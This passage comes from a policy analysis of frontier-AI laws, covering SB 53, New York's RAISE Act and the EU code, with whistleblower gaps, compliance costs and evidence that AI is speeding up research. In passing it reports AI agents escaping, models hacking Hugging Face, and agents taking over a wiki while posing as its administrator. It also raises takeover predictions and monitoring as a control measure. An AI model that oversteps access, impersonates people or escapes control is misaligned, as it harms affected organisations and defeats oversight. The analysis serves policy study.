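The main criticism of the whistleblower protections is that they cover too few people. Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Under the final definition, a safety researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities is covered. An engineer who works on the company's servers and happens to see an agent escaping probably isn't, and neither is a contractor who does the same testing as the researcher.

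Older laws fill part of the gap. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in general when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. The server engineer could probably rely on it to report an agent that had broken into another company, since unauthorized computer access can be a crime. Industry groups argued similarly against whistleblower clauses in AB 1405, saying existing protections were robust.

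But much of what worries people about frontier AI is legal. If a company released a model knowing it could help someone make a nerve agent, the company might break no law, particularly if its framework was vague. SB 53 protects a safety researcher who reports that danger to the Attorney General, whereas the older law might not. The engineer and the contractor would report it at their own risk.

AB 1405 protects an outside auditor's employees if they report misconduct by the audit firm, but not if they report a danger they discover at the AI company. SB 53 doesn't protect them either, because they don't work for the developer.

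Whistleblower protection also varies between jurisdictions. Davis Polk notes that New York's final law has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois uses California's narrow definition of a covered employee. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it covers contractors, trainees and former workers. California could bring its law closer to the European one by covering anyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors and outside auditors. That would require few new documents from companies and protect more of the people likely to notice when a published report is wrong.

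## What compliance costs

The paperwork these rules require probably costs a large AI developer a few million dollars a year, a tiny share of revenue for most of the companies covered. Delayed releases, leaked secrets and unnecessary later rules could each cost far more, but those costs are much harder to estimate.

### What the regulators spend

California's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, according to the state Senate's September 2025 floor analysis. The money would mainly pay for eight staff, including attorneys, analysts and IT specialists, at roughly $250,000 each. The department said it could not do the work without extra funding.

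That estimate includes the cost of reviewing incident reports, a job the final law gives to Cal OES. The analysis gives no cost for Cal OES, and it lists the Labor Commissioner's cost of enforcing the whistleblower rules as unknown but potentially significant. If Cal OES needed as much money as the Department of Justice, the state would spend about $4 million a year.

New York instead charges large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the full cost of administering its law, the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Neither California's law nor earlier versions of New York's bill had such a charge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York Department of Financial Services normally gets all its funding from the businesses it regulates, but in this case only a handful of AI companies will share the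 cost.

The act sets no budget for the new office. If the office grew to 20 staff at California's figure of $250,000 each, it would cost $5 million a year. Eight companies sharing that equally would pay $625,000 each, and five would pay $1 million each. The act doesn't define "pro rata", so the office might instead divide the cost in proportion to revenue. If the covered companies had a combined revenue of $1 trillion, one with revenue of $500 million would owe $2,500.

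The EU's AI Office was hiring 38 more people in late 2026 to monitor AI companies. At California's cost per position, they would cost $9.5 million a year, though European salaries may be lower.

### What SB 53 adds to a company's costs

The state's fiscal analysis covers only public spending, so an estimate for companies has to start from assumptions about the work involved.

Companies were doing much of that work before the law. New York's legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework an industry best practice. Supporters of SB 53 told the California Senate that its requirements were minimal compared with what large companies were doing voluntarily. These supporters included the bill's sponsors, who had an interest in making compliance look cheap, but companies can indeed reuse their existing system cards.

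Suppose a company releases six new or substantially modified frontier models a year. Its staff cost $250 an hour including overheads, or about $500,000 a year each, and its outside lawyers charge $1,000 an hour. Without the law, it would still do three-quarters of the work on its framework and model reports, but none of the other compliance work. The hours in the table are also assumptions.

| Task | Effort per year | Full cost | Cost the law adds |
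|---|---|---|---|
| Review and update the safety framework | 1,000 hours | $250,000 | $62,500 |
| Write six model reports | 1,800 hours | $450,000 | $112,500 |
| Write four summaries of internal-use risks | 600 hours | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Track and report incidents | 1,000 hours | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Run the whistleblower channel | 400 hours | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Get outside legal advice | 500 hours | $500,000 | $500,000 |
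| Total | 5,300 hours | $1.7 million | About $1.2 million |

If companies would have stopped publishing without the law, the full $1.7 million is a cost of the law. Supporters who credit the law with keeping companies publishing can't leave out the cost of that work.

The table leaves out safety tests because SB 53 doesn't require any particular test. But a company might run extra tests to avoid breaking a published promise. One extra round per model, at $500,000 a round, would add $3 million a year, more than all the paperwork costs.

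### Adding New York and Europe

For New York, the same company might spend 500 staff hours on the disclosure statement and a procedure for reporting within 72 hours, plus 200 hours of outside legal advice. That comes to $325,000. With a $1 million share of the office's costs, the total is about $1.3 million.

The EU code costs more because the AI Office wants full reports and outside tests. The company might spend $1.5 million on six model reports, at 1,000 hours each, and $3 million on outside tests. Incident monitoring could take another 2,000 hours, or $500,000, and legal advice could cost $1 million. The total of $6 million is probably an overestimate for a company that already pays outside testers, or that can skip the outside tests because its new models are similar enough to earlier ones.

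A good official figure would be better than these guesses. Rinehart (2025) notes in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that the EU and the UK have estimated the cost of AI regulation. But he wrote almost four months before the code came out, so those estimates can't reflect the code's final text.

Complying with all three sets of rules would cost this company about $8.5 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue for companies of three sizes.

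| Annual revenue | SB 53 alone ($1.2 million) | All three ($8.5 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.24% | 1.7% |
| $20 billion | 0.006% | 0.04% |
| $350 billion | 0.0003% | 0.002% |

If these cost estimates are ten times too low, compliance would still take only about 0.4% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue, but it would take 17% at one with $500 million, which would be a serious burden. We can therefore be much more confident that compliance is cheap for the largest companies than for the smallest ones with the full set of duties.

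The five to eight companies that the American laws are thought to cover would together spend roughly $43 million to $65 million a year on compliance, somewhat more than the $40 million in the earlier hypothetical example. SB 53 accounts for only about $6 million to $9 million of that. The code's total cost is higher than its share of this estimate because other developers also have European duties.

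### Checking the estimate

The closest official comparison is a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024). Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws, and owners of very large computing clusters would have had to notify the department every quarter. The department would then have asked about their training plans, security and safety tests, and given them 30 days to answer.

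The department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and that zero to 15 companies were above the thresholds. Rinehart divides the hours by 15 to get 333 per company. If only five companies shared the work, each would spend 1,000 hours. At $250 an hour, each company's cost would be about $83,000 to $250,000.

The 5,300 hours assumed for SB 53 are at least five times the hours estimated for the federal rule. Some of the gap makes sense, since the federal rule didn't require a public framework, incident reports or a whistleblower channel. The SB 53 requirement most like the federal rule is the quarterly summary of internal-use risks, and the 600 hours assumed for those summaries are within the federal range.

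Trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, objected that the 5,000 hours were far too low. The highest outside figure Rinehart quotes, from the head of a cryptocurrency payments firm, is $815,500 a year per company, which is less than the $1.2 million assumed for SB 53. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. This is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that 5,300 hours is too low for a broader law.

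Official estimates can be wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, which found that one estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Economists working for California expected a business to spend 120 hours on risk assessments in the first year of a privacy rule, and 15% to 30% of the first-year cost in later years. Frontier AI risks are much harder to assess, so the estimate is useful mainly for showing how costs change over time. SB 53's costs would probably fall less after the first year because every new model needs a new report.

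### Delayed releases and leaked secrets

A delay could easily cost more than the paperwork. If a new model would raise a company's $20 billion annual revenue by 10%, each week of delay would postpone about $38 million in revenue, more than four times the assumed annual cost of all three sets of rules. The company would still receive most of that money later, unless customers moved to a rival in the meantime.

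But writing reports shouldn't delay a release for long, since staff can draft them during testing and the EU code allows an interim version.

Safeguards cause longer delays. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the company paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls. The state laws did not require that pause, but the EU code's condition on acceptable risk could require one. Such a delay is a real drawback, but it may also prevent an accident.

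The cost of leaks is harder to estimate. Redactions and the exemptions from public records requests reduce the risk, but each new regulator that holds confidential files gives hackers another target. The Commerce Department acknowledged that the information it planned to collect was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

New York protects companies somewhat less than California does when officials share reports, because its office "may consider" the risks to trade secrets and security but doesn't have to.

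The danger of a report being stolen depends on how much it contains. A thief would learn little from a short California incident report and much more from an unredacted European model report. A regulator could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material on the company's premises. Illinois will let companies require their auditors to do this.

### Do the rules protect large companies from competition?

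Compliance costs don't shrink in proportion to a company's size, so they could give the biggest developers an advantage over smaller rivals.

The usual reply is that small companies don't train frontier models. *SB 53 FAQs*, which defends an earlier draft of the bill, cites expert estimates that a training run at the threshold would cost "high tens of millions of dollars". Suppose a start-up spends $80 million on a run and 500 staff hours on the lighter duties for smaller developers. The paperwork would cost $125,000, or 0.16% of the cost of training. If cheaper chips cut the cost of the same run to $8 million, the share would rise to 1.6%, which is still modest.

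A company whose revenue passes $500 million takes on the heavier duties in both states. Those duties would cost at most about $2.5 million a year by the estimates above, which is less than two days' revenue. That cost is unlikely to stop a company from growing.

Lobbying positions on SB 53 don't suggest that the bill favored big companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded Anthropic in support, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and TechNet opposed it unless amended. This evidence is only suggestive, since trade groups also represent smaller companies and often oppose new regulation on principle.

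The objection is stronger against OpenAI's August 2026 proposal, which would require developers to monitor models during training and testing. OpenAI says its own new safeguards "require meaningful compute" and engineering work, and these two costs affect small companies differently.

Suppose monitoring adds 2% to the computing bill for training and testing. A company that spends $5 billion on computing would pay an extra $100 million, and one that spends $80 million would pay an extra $1.6 million, so the burden is proportionate. But if building the monitoring system also costs $20 million, that is 0.4% of the larger company's computing bill and 25% of the smaller one's. Lawmakers could reduce that gap by encouraging companies to share monitoring software.

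### Several states, one subject

New York's law creates less duplicate work than *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by lawyers at Wiley, suggests in calling it "another unique state standard". Morrison Foerster notes that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a company can publish one set of documents for both. The two states also require the same four items in an incident report. A company that writes its report within New York's 72 hours can send a copy to California well before that state's 15-day deadline.

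SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from adding their own rules for frontier models.

If ten states each required what New York does, a company would spend about $3.3 million a year on filings and legal advice. If each state also charged it $1 million to fund a regulator, the total would be over $13 million. Most of the savings would therefore come from states sharing a regulator's office rather than aligning their forms. Narayan proposes a secure platform for exchanging reports, which would be a start.

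But the forms may not stay aligned. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to ask for more, such as copies of safety frameworks, and California's legislature could change its law in a different direction.

California and New York have both tried to avoid duplicating any future federal system. Their laws let a company meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. New York, unlike California, also requires the company to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time, which keeps the state informed and costs the company almost nothing.

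These clauses save little money because they cover only incident reporting. Companies would still have to publish frameworks and model reports and file internal-use summaries. If an incident report takes 40 hours, skipping a second one saves $10,000. The larger benefit is that a company could follow one set of instructions during an emergency.

They could also make voluntary federal guidance binding. If a state designates a guidance document as a way to comply and a company chooses that option, the company violates state law if it fails to meet the guidance.

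### Will disclosure lead to heavier regulation?

Some companies might accept today's reporting duties but worry, with some reason, about what comes next. In September 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul said New York could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch", Spangler reported. California's November recommendations go further.

But legislators have also weakened these laws under pressure from industry, so the rules are not steadily getting stricter. Before passing SB 53, California dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York cut its fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

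A disclosure law could cost companies money by making a later, unnecessary rule more likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state will adopt such a rule, and that it would cost companies $500 million a year. The expected cost is $100 million a year, far more than the paperwork, but the disclosure law is responsible only for the amount by which it raises that chance. If it raises the chance to 22%, it adds $10 million a year to the expected cost. If better information makes a bad rule less likely, the law lowers the expected cost.

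A stricter rule whose benefits exceed its costs shouldn't count against disclosure at all.

### The federal campaign against state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order created a task force to bring lawsuits. It also threatened states with the loss of federal broadband money, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

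Davis Wright Tremaine describes two legal arguments the federal government could use against New York's law. One is that forcing companies to publish safety frameworks compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts. The other is that New York would in effect decide how developers manage their models everywhere, which could interfere with interstate commerce.

The firm wrote this before New York amended its law, and the amendments probably weaken both arguments. Companies now choose most of what they promise in their frameworks, so the state is not dictating a particular view of safety. The frameworks also match California's, which weakens the claim that state standards conflict. The compelled-speech argument still has some force because companies still have to publish something.

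An executive order cannot repeal a state law. A court would have to strike the law down, or Congress would have to override it. In March 2026 the White House published a policy framework calling on Congress to override state laws, including those on "AI development", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Such an override would cover much of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do.

States have continued to pass and implement AI laws despite federal opposition. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the executive order, and Illinois passed its own law in 2026. In September, a White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". Chip Dispatch reported that New York still opened its registration portal on 10 November. In early December, SB 53 was still in force and New York's law was due to take effect on 1 January.

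If Congress overrode both state laws, a company would save at most about $2.5 million of its estimated $8.5 million a year in compliance costs, because the European duties would remain. A federal law with the same duties as California's would save even less, mainly New York's fee and the cost of extra legal advice. Companies would gain more from knowing which rules will last, since they are now hiring staff and writing procedures for laws that Congress might override.

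## How the rules fare if progress speeds up or stalls

The pace of AI progress changes a developer's compliance costs only modestly. It affects the benefits much more, because a report helps only if someone reads it in time to act, and because some reports stop containing anything new once models stop improving. In late 2026, the evidence pointed toward faster progress.

### Evidence that progress is speeding up

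From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR see its internal training data and the benchmark scores of its unreleased models, and interview its researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

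The margin of error is large. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised METR. The public part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. That score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other assumptions about task difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later rise look bigger than it is.

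METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the increase. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role at first, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. METR calls this a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

Doubling the overall rate of AI progress takes far more than twice as much research work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works through the arithmetic. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better methods. Suppose each supplied half of the old growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally,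 so that the pace of discovery rises with the square root of each, tripling that pace without extra compute takes nine times as much work.

Cotra estimates the speed-up in research work at four to nine times when the acceleration began and perhaps ten times now, since each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster, which METR treats as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If Cotra's arithmetic is roughly right, these figures are compatible with models improving only twice as fast, and a shortage of compute for experiments reduces AI's help but doesn't eliminate it.

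Anthropic also told investors on 10 November, in a filing for its sale of shares, that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Its safety policy sets that threshold at two years' worth of progress in one year, observed or expected, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the filing. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that the company might not notice an acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred.

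The public learned of this because securities law makes a company disclose important facts before selling shares, not because of SB 53. SB 53 doesn't require a company to say publicly that it has crossed a threshold in its own policy, and Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A developer that stays private could therefore reach the same conclusion without telling anyone outside the company.

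There are good reasons not to read too much into the reported doubling of Anthropic's development speed. AP (2026) summarized METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the condition that the tasks be well specified. METR's assessment also covers only one company. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Some tasks in that update required judgment, such as designing new evaluations. METR staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If progress is limited mainly by choosing the next experiment, faster coding may add little more.

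AI progress already appears to be speeding up, so anyone who expects a plateau has to argue that one might begin later, perhaps when money, chips or electricity run short.

### Deadlines against model releases

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By autumn the company's system cards were closer together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, dates the Opus 5.5 card to late September, and the Mythos 5.2 card followed about six weeks later, on 9 November. These gaps are only a rough guide to the time between model generations, because Opus and Mythos are different product lines and some releases are minor.

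The table expresses each legal interval as a number of gaps between releases. The last column assumes that the six-week gap halves again.

| Interval in the rules | Releases 2.5 months apart | Releases 6 weeks apart | Releases 3 weeks apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York incident report) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 15 days (California incident report) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 months (internal-use summary) | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
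| 1 year (framework review, state's summary of incidents) | 4.8 | 8.7 | 17 |

California's 15-day reporting deadline looks tolerable by this measure. If releases come six weeks apart, a prompt report reaches Cal OES before the next release. Detection causes longer delays than the deadline does. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes the OpenAI agents that took over a German-language wiki and, on 26 May, began posing as one of its administrators. The public heard about it in early September, more than three months later, although OpenAI seems to have known long before. A five-day deadline would have changed nothing, because nobody had to file a report.

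The internal-use summaries are less suited to fast progress. A company that finishes a risk assessment just after sending one summary can wait three months to report it in the next, and if assessments are spread evenly, the average wait is about six weeks. By then staff may be using a newer model. If progress doubles in speed, three months will bring as much change as six months used to, so a legislature that thought three months was the right interval in 2025 should then want a summary about every six weeks.

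Monthly summaries would be affordable. If each summary takes 150 hours, as assumed earlier, going from four a year to 12 would cost a company another $300,000 a year. But the company chooses the schedule, and Cal OES has no express power to ask for a faster one.

The yearly intervals in the table matter less for companies than they seem to. A developer whose models are changing quickly will usually revise its framework before the year is up, and it must publish each material change within 30 days. The delay affects legislators more, because Cal OES's yearly summary could describe an incident almost 12 months after the agency reviewed it. The agency can send individual reports to the legislature sooner, so how quickly legislators learn of an incident depends largely on whether its staff choose to do that.

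Model reports keep up best with faster progress because each release triggers a new one. The Opus 5.5 card estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, and Mowshowitz cites a figure of about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model. Within six weeks of the Opus card, METR's estimate was 1.9. A yearly report would have missed these changes. But reports triggered by release don't cover models that stay inside the company, and if progress speeds up, those are the models doing the research.

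In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimates from METR's chart that Anthropic's best internal model led its best public one by an average of about five index points from late February to late September 2026. Brinton would bar companies from using unreleased models for their own research, so every model that speeds up research would have a public report. But a company would then have a strong motive to release a dangerous model early so that its own staff could use it. Requiring a model report when most employees get access would provide much of the same information without that incentive.

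### What the redactions mean for disclosure

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes forecasts for future models and, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for believing that AI causes most of the speed-up. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

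The company's explanation is plausible, because details that show how AI speeds up research could also show a rival how to do it. Companies therefore have more reason to withhold evidence of acceleration when that evidence is stronger. As a result, a law that relies on public documents will work least well for finding out how much AI is speeding up research, which is the most important thing to know if progress is accelerating.

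Confidential filing avoids part of this conflict. In the text reproduced by AGORA, SB 53's redaction clause covers only documents that a company publishes, so a company has no express right to redact the summaries it sends to Cal OES. But the company writes those summaries and can leave out sensitive details. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full METR report. That would get around the company's choice of what to include, but it would be a clumsy way to collect routine information.

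Outside readers with access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report improved on what the company published. Anthropic said in the public version that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, so the public statement was accurate but gave readers the wrong impression of how close the call was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold already. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

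Careful outside review is valuable, but at its current pace it arrives late. METR (2026), a review of Anthropic's February risk report, appeared in May. It objected that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample. The review of the August report came out 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models it assessed, and Opus 5.5 was released in the meantime.

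METR's terms with Anthropic allowed METR to say whether its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Lawmakers could easily copy this arrangement. SB 53 requires only that the company describe what kind of material it removed and why, which tells readers less than a statement from an outside reviewer who has seen the material and can say whether it affected the conclusions.

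The METR assessment is good evidence that disclosure can be informative when progress is fast. But because no law required Anthropic to give METR access, it is weak evidence that SB 53 leads to such disclosure.

### Limits now, or information first

Some people think reporting is irrelevant if progress is this fast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that after METR's assessment, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI systems might be able to take control from people within six to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to slow down.

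The time it takes to legislate is a reason to have these laws in place already. A California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, almost 14 months after METR's publication. If AI progress doubled its pace, those months would bring more than two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Even an accurate warning may therefore be useless if lawmakers start work on a bill only after receiving it.

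Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues instead that talk of auditing and verifying is premature, because researchers need open evidence before they can write a standard worth enforcing. Companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

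By METR's figures, AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions that mostly fit the public data about equally well. If a law barred developers from letting AI more than double the pace of progress, a court could not tell whether Anthropic had broken it, and a company could choose the assumption that put it under the limit.

*Plan A*, a much more ambitious proposal from the team behind *AI 2027*, would have the United States and China agree to let each other see all AI research, then negotiate bans on whatever looks dangerous. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that nearly anything one AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs, would be open to everyone. A quarterly summary filed in confidence is a very small step by comparison. The plan would also expose the trade secrets that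 Anthropic's redactions protect, so companies would resist it unless every serious competitor had to join.

Cotra's argument is stronger against limits on the pace of AI progress than against precautions that don't depend on measuring acceleration, such as monitoring AI agents that work inside the company or keeping records that an investigator can check. Anthropic's policy already calls for some of these precautions at its threshold, including recording critical development activity and using AI to look for dangerous behavior by staff and models. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Legislation is suited to precautions that a company would accept only if its rivals had to accept them too.

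Lawmakers could also write a statute that requires outside monitoring once a company's own assessment shows that the pace of AI progress has doubled. Not having to pass a new bill at that point would save a year or more. But companies would have a reason to report a pace just under double, so the scheme would need an outside evaluator with the kind of access METR has, a right to publish its disagreement, and some protection from being dropped by the company that hired it.

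Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, takes a middle position. It lists recursive self-improvement among the challenges California still has to meet and regards SB 53 as a first step. That description is fair, but it also amounts to admitting that the law was not designed for the path AI now seems to be on.

### Harms that continue on a plateau

If AI progress stopped in 2027, much of the danger would remain in 2030, and some of it would have grown.

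Wider use is the simplest reason accidents could increase even if models stop improving. The expected number of accidents is the number of tasks multiplied by the chance that a task causes serious harm. A model that causes serious harm once in ten million tasks and performs a billion tasks a year would cause about 100 accidents a year. If its use grew by 50% a year, the same model would cause about 340 a year three years later. Growth of 50% would be a sharp slowdown. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue is an imperfect measure of use because prices change, but businesses clearly haven't finished adopting the models that already exist.

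Misuse can also increase without better models. Criminals share the prompts that work, and programmers build tools that let an old model do new things. Defenders learn too, and a bank has more time to fix its software if the model used to attack it stays the same. Which side gains more probably depends on the kind of attack, and incident reports are one of the few ways to find out.

If progress stalls, the most serious problem may be cheaper copies of frontier models. Developers of open-weight models, who trail the frontier while it is moving, catch up when it stops. Anyone can then download a dangerous ability that three or four companies once guarded, and no company monitors how people use it. For a while, chips would also keep getting cheaper and training methods more efficient, and a comparable model trained with less compute could fall outside the state laws altogether.

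If progress stalls, some of the paperwork becomes repetitive. The internal-use summary is the clearest case, since a company might truthfully tell Cal OES the same thing 12 times in three years. Framework reviews would also produce few changes. Model reports mostly avoid this problem because a company that releases fewer models writes fewer reports, although minor variants could still lead to some reports with little new information.

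Incident reports become more useful if progress stalls, because each model stays in use longer and generates more of them. If rare events happen independently, the uncertainty in a count is roughly its square root. A regulator that receives five reports about a model before a new model replaces it knows the accident rate to within about 45%. If the same model stays in use for three years and produces 60 reports, the uncertainty falls to about 13%. The regulator could then see whether a safeguard had reduced accidents by a third, which five reports would be too few to show.

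### Aviation's near misses

Commercial aviation shows what reporting can do when a technology changes slowly. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system carried the warning to TWA.

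The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives around 100,000 reports a year and has collected about two million. Analysts remove identifying details and send out alerts about urgent hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

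The system has kept producing useful reports for half a century, although the basic design of airliners changes little from one decade to the next. That is encouraging for AI incident reporting if progress stalls, but SB 53 copies very little of the system. California collects reports of a few severe events from companies, without offering them anything comparable to what pilots, controllers, mechanics and other individuals get for reporting near misses in aviation. A handful of developers will never file 100,000 reports, but thousands of their engineers and customers might report a near miss if doing so were safe and easy.

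Aviation also shows that regulators can have plenty of safety information and still fail to act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then searched existing records for October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near that airport. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Evidence of the danger had accumulated for three years, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

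### Crash reports for automated driving

Self-driving cars are the closer comparison, because the companies themselves must report crashes. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report serious crashes within one day of learning about them. The order covered automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that still need a human at the wheel. Companies had to report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly.

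The first figures, published a year later, covered 130 crashes of automated vehicles and 392 involving driver assistance, of which 273 involved Teslas. This didn't show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous, because Tesla had many more such cars on the road and used data they sent back to learn of crashes that other manufacturers might never hear of. The agency hadn't collected miles driven, so nobody could calculate crash rates from the counts. California is about to repeat this mistake, since SB 53 doesn't require developers to report how much people use their models.

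The order did give the agency something to enforce. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise's first reports left out the dragging, and the agency later fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reporting. A court or regulator can judge an omission like that fairly easily, and much faster than it could have judged whether the car was safe enough.

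The agency then loosened the rule with an amendment that took effect in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing, and they have to report minor crashes of automated vehicles only if property damage exceeds $1,000. The Transportation Department presented this as cutting red tape. Some of the changes were sensible, because a report written after five days is likely to be more accurate, and few people need reports of scraped bumpers. But losing those driver-assistance crashes from the record makes it harder for researchers to compare one year with the next.

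This happened four years after the order, while the technology was still improving and robotaxis were spreading to new cities. A rule can lose support even while progress continues, as this one did because of a new administration and complaints from the industry.

### A stall that is only apparent

A plateau in AI progress would look much the same to outsiders as a decision to stop releasing models. A company might hold back its best model because it is too dangerous or too expensive to serve, or because using it privately is worth more than selling it.

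Something like this has already affected the evidence on acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That argument fails once the internal models are included. If Anthropic had released nothing after the summer, the public record might have looked like a stall while the company's research was speeding up.

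Internal-use summaries are the only regular filings in California that could show whether an apparent stall in AI progress is real. It would be a mistake for a legislature to drop them first to save money, even if they looked like the most pointless of the duties during a long quiet period. Relaxing the rules because lawmakers wrongly believed that AI had stopped improving could do far more harm than requiring a few hundred pages of repetitive text.

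It is doubtful that the present summaries would work. A company could report "low risk" every quarter while its internal models improved rapidly. It doesn't have to give their benchmark scores or say when staff began using them. Brinsa considers the date on which most employees could use a model one of the most useful in METR's assessment, because it puts internal and public models on the same timeline. Cal OES could learn a good deal from a short annex giving that date and comparing the model's scores with those of the best public model. A company could prepare the annex in a few hours.

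The AI Office has a better chance, because signatories of the EU code must forecast when they expect to pass their next risk tier and describe their development plans for the next six months. If signatories kept forecasting that they would pass the next tier soon while public releases stopped, the office would have reason to ask why.

### When attention fades

Some features of the rules should help them outlast public interest. New York funds its office by charging developers, so the office's budget doesn't depend on legislators staying worried about AI. California requires state agencies to report on the subject each January. A statute is also harder to loosen than NHTSA's order, which the agency could amend on its own.

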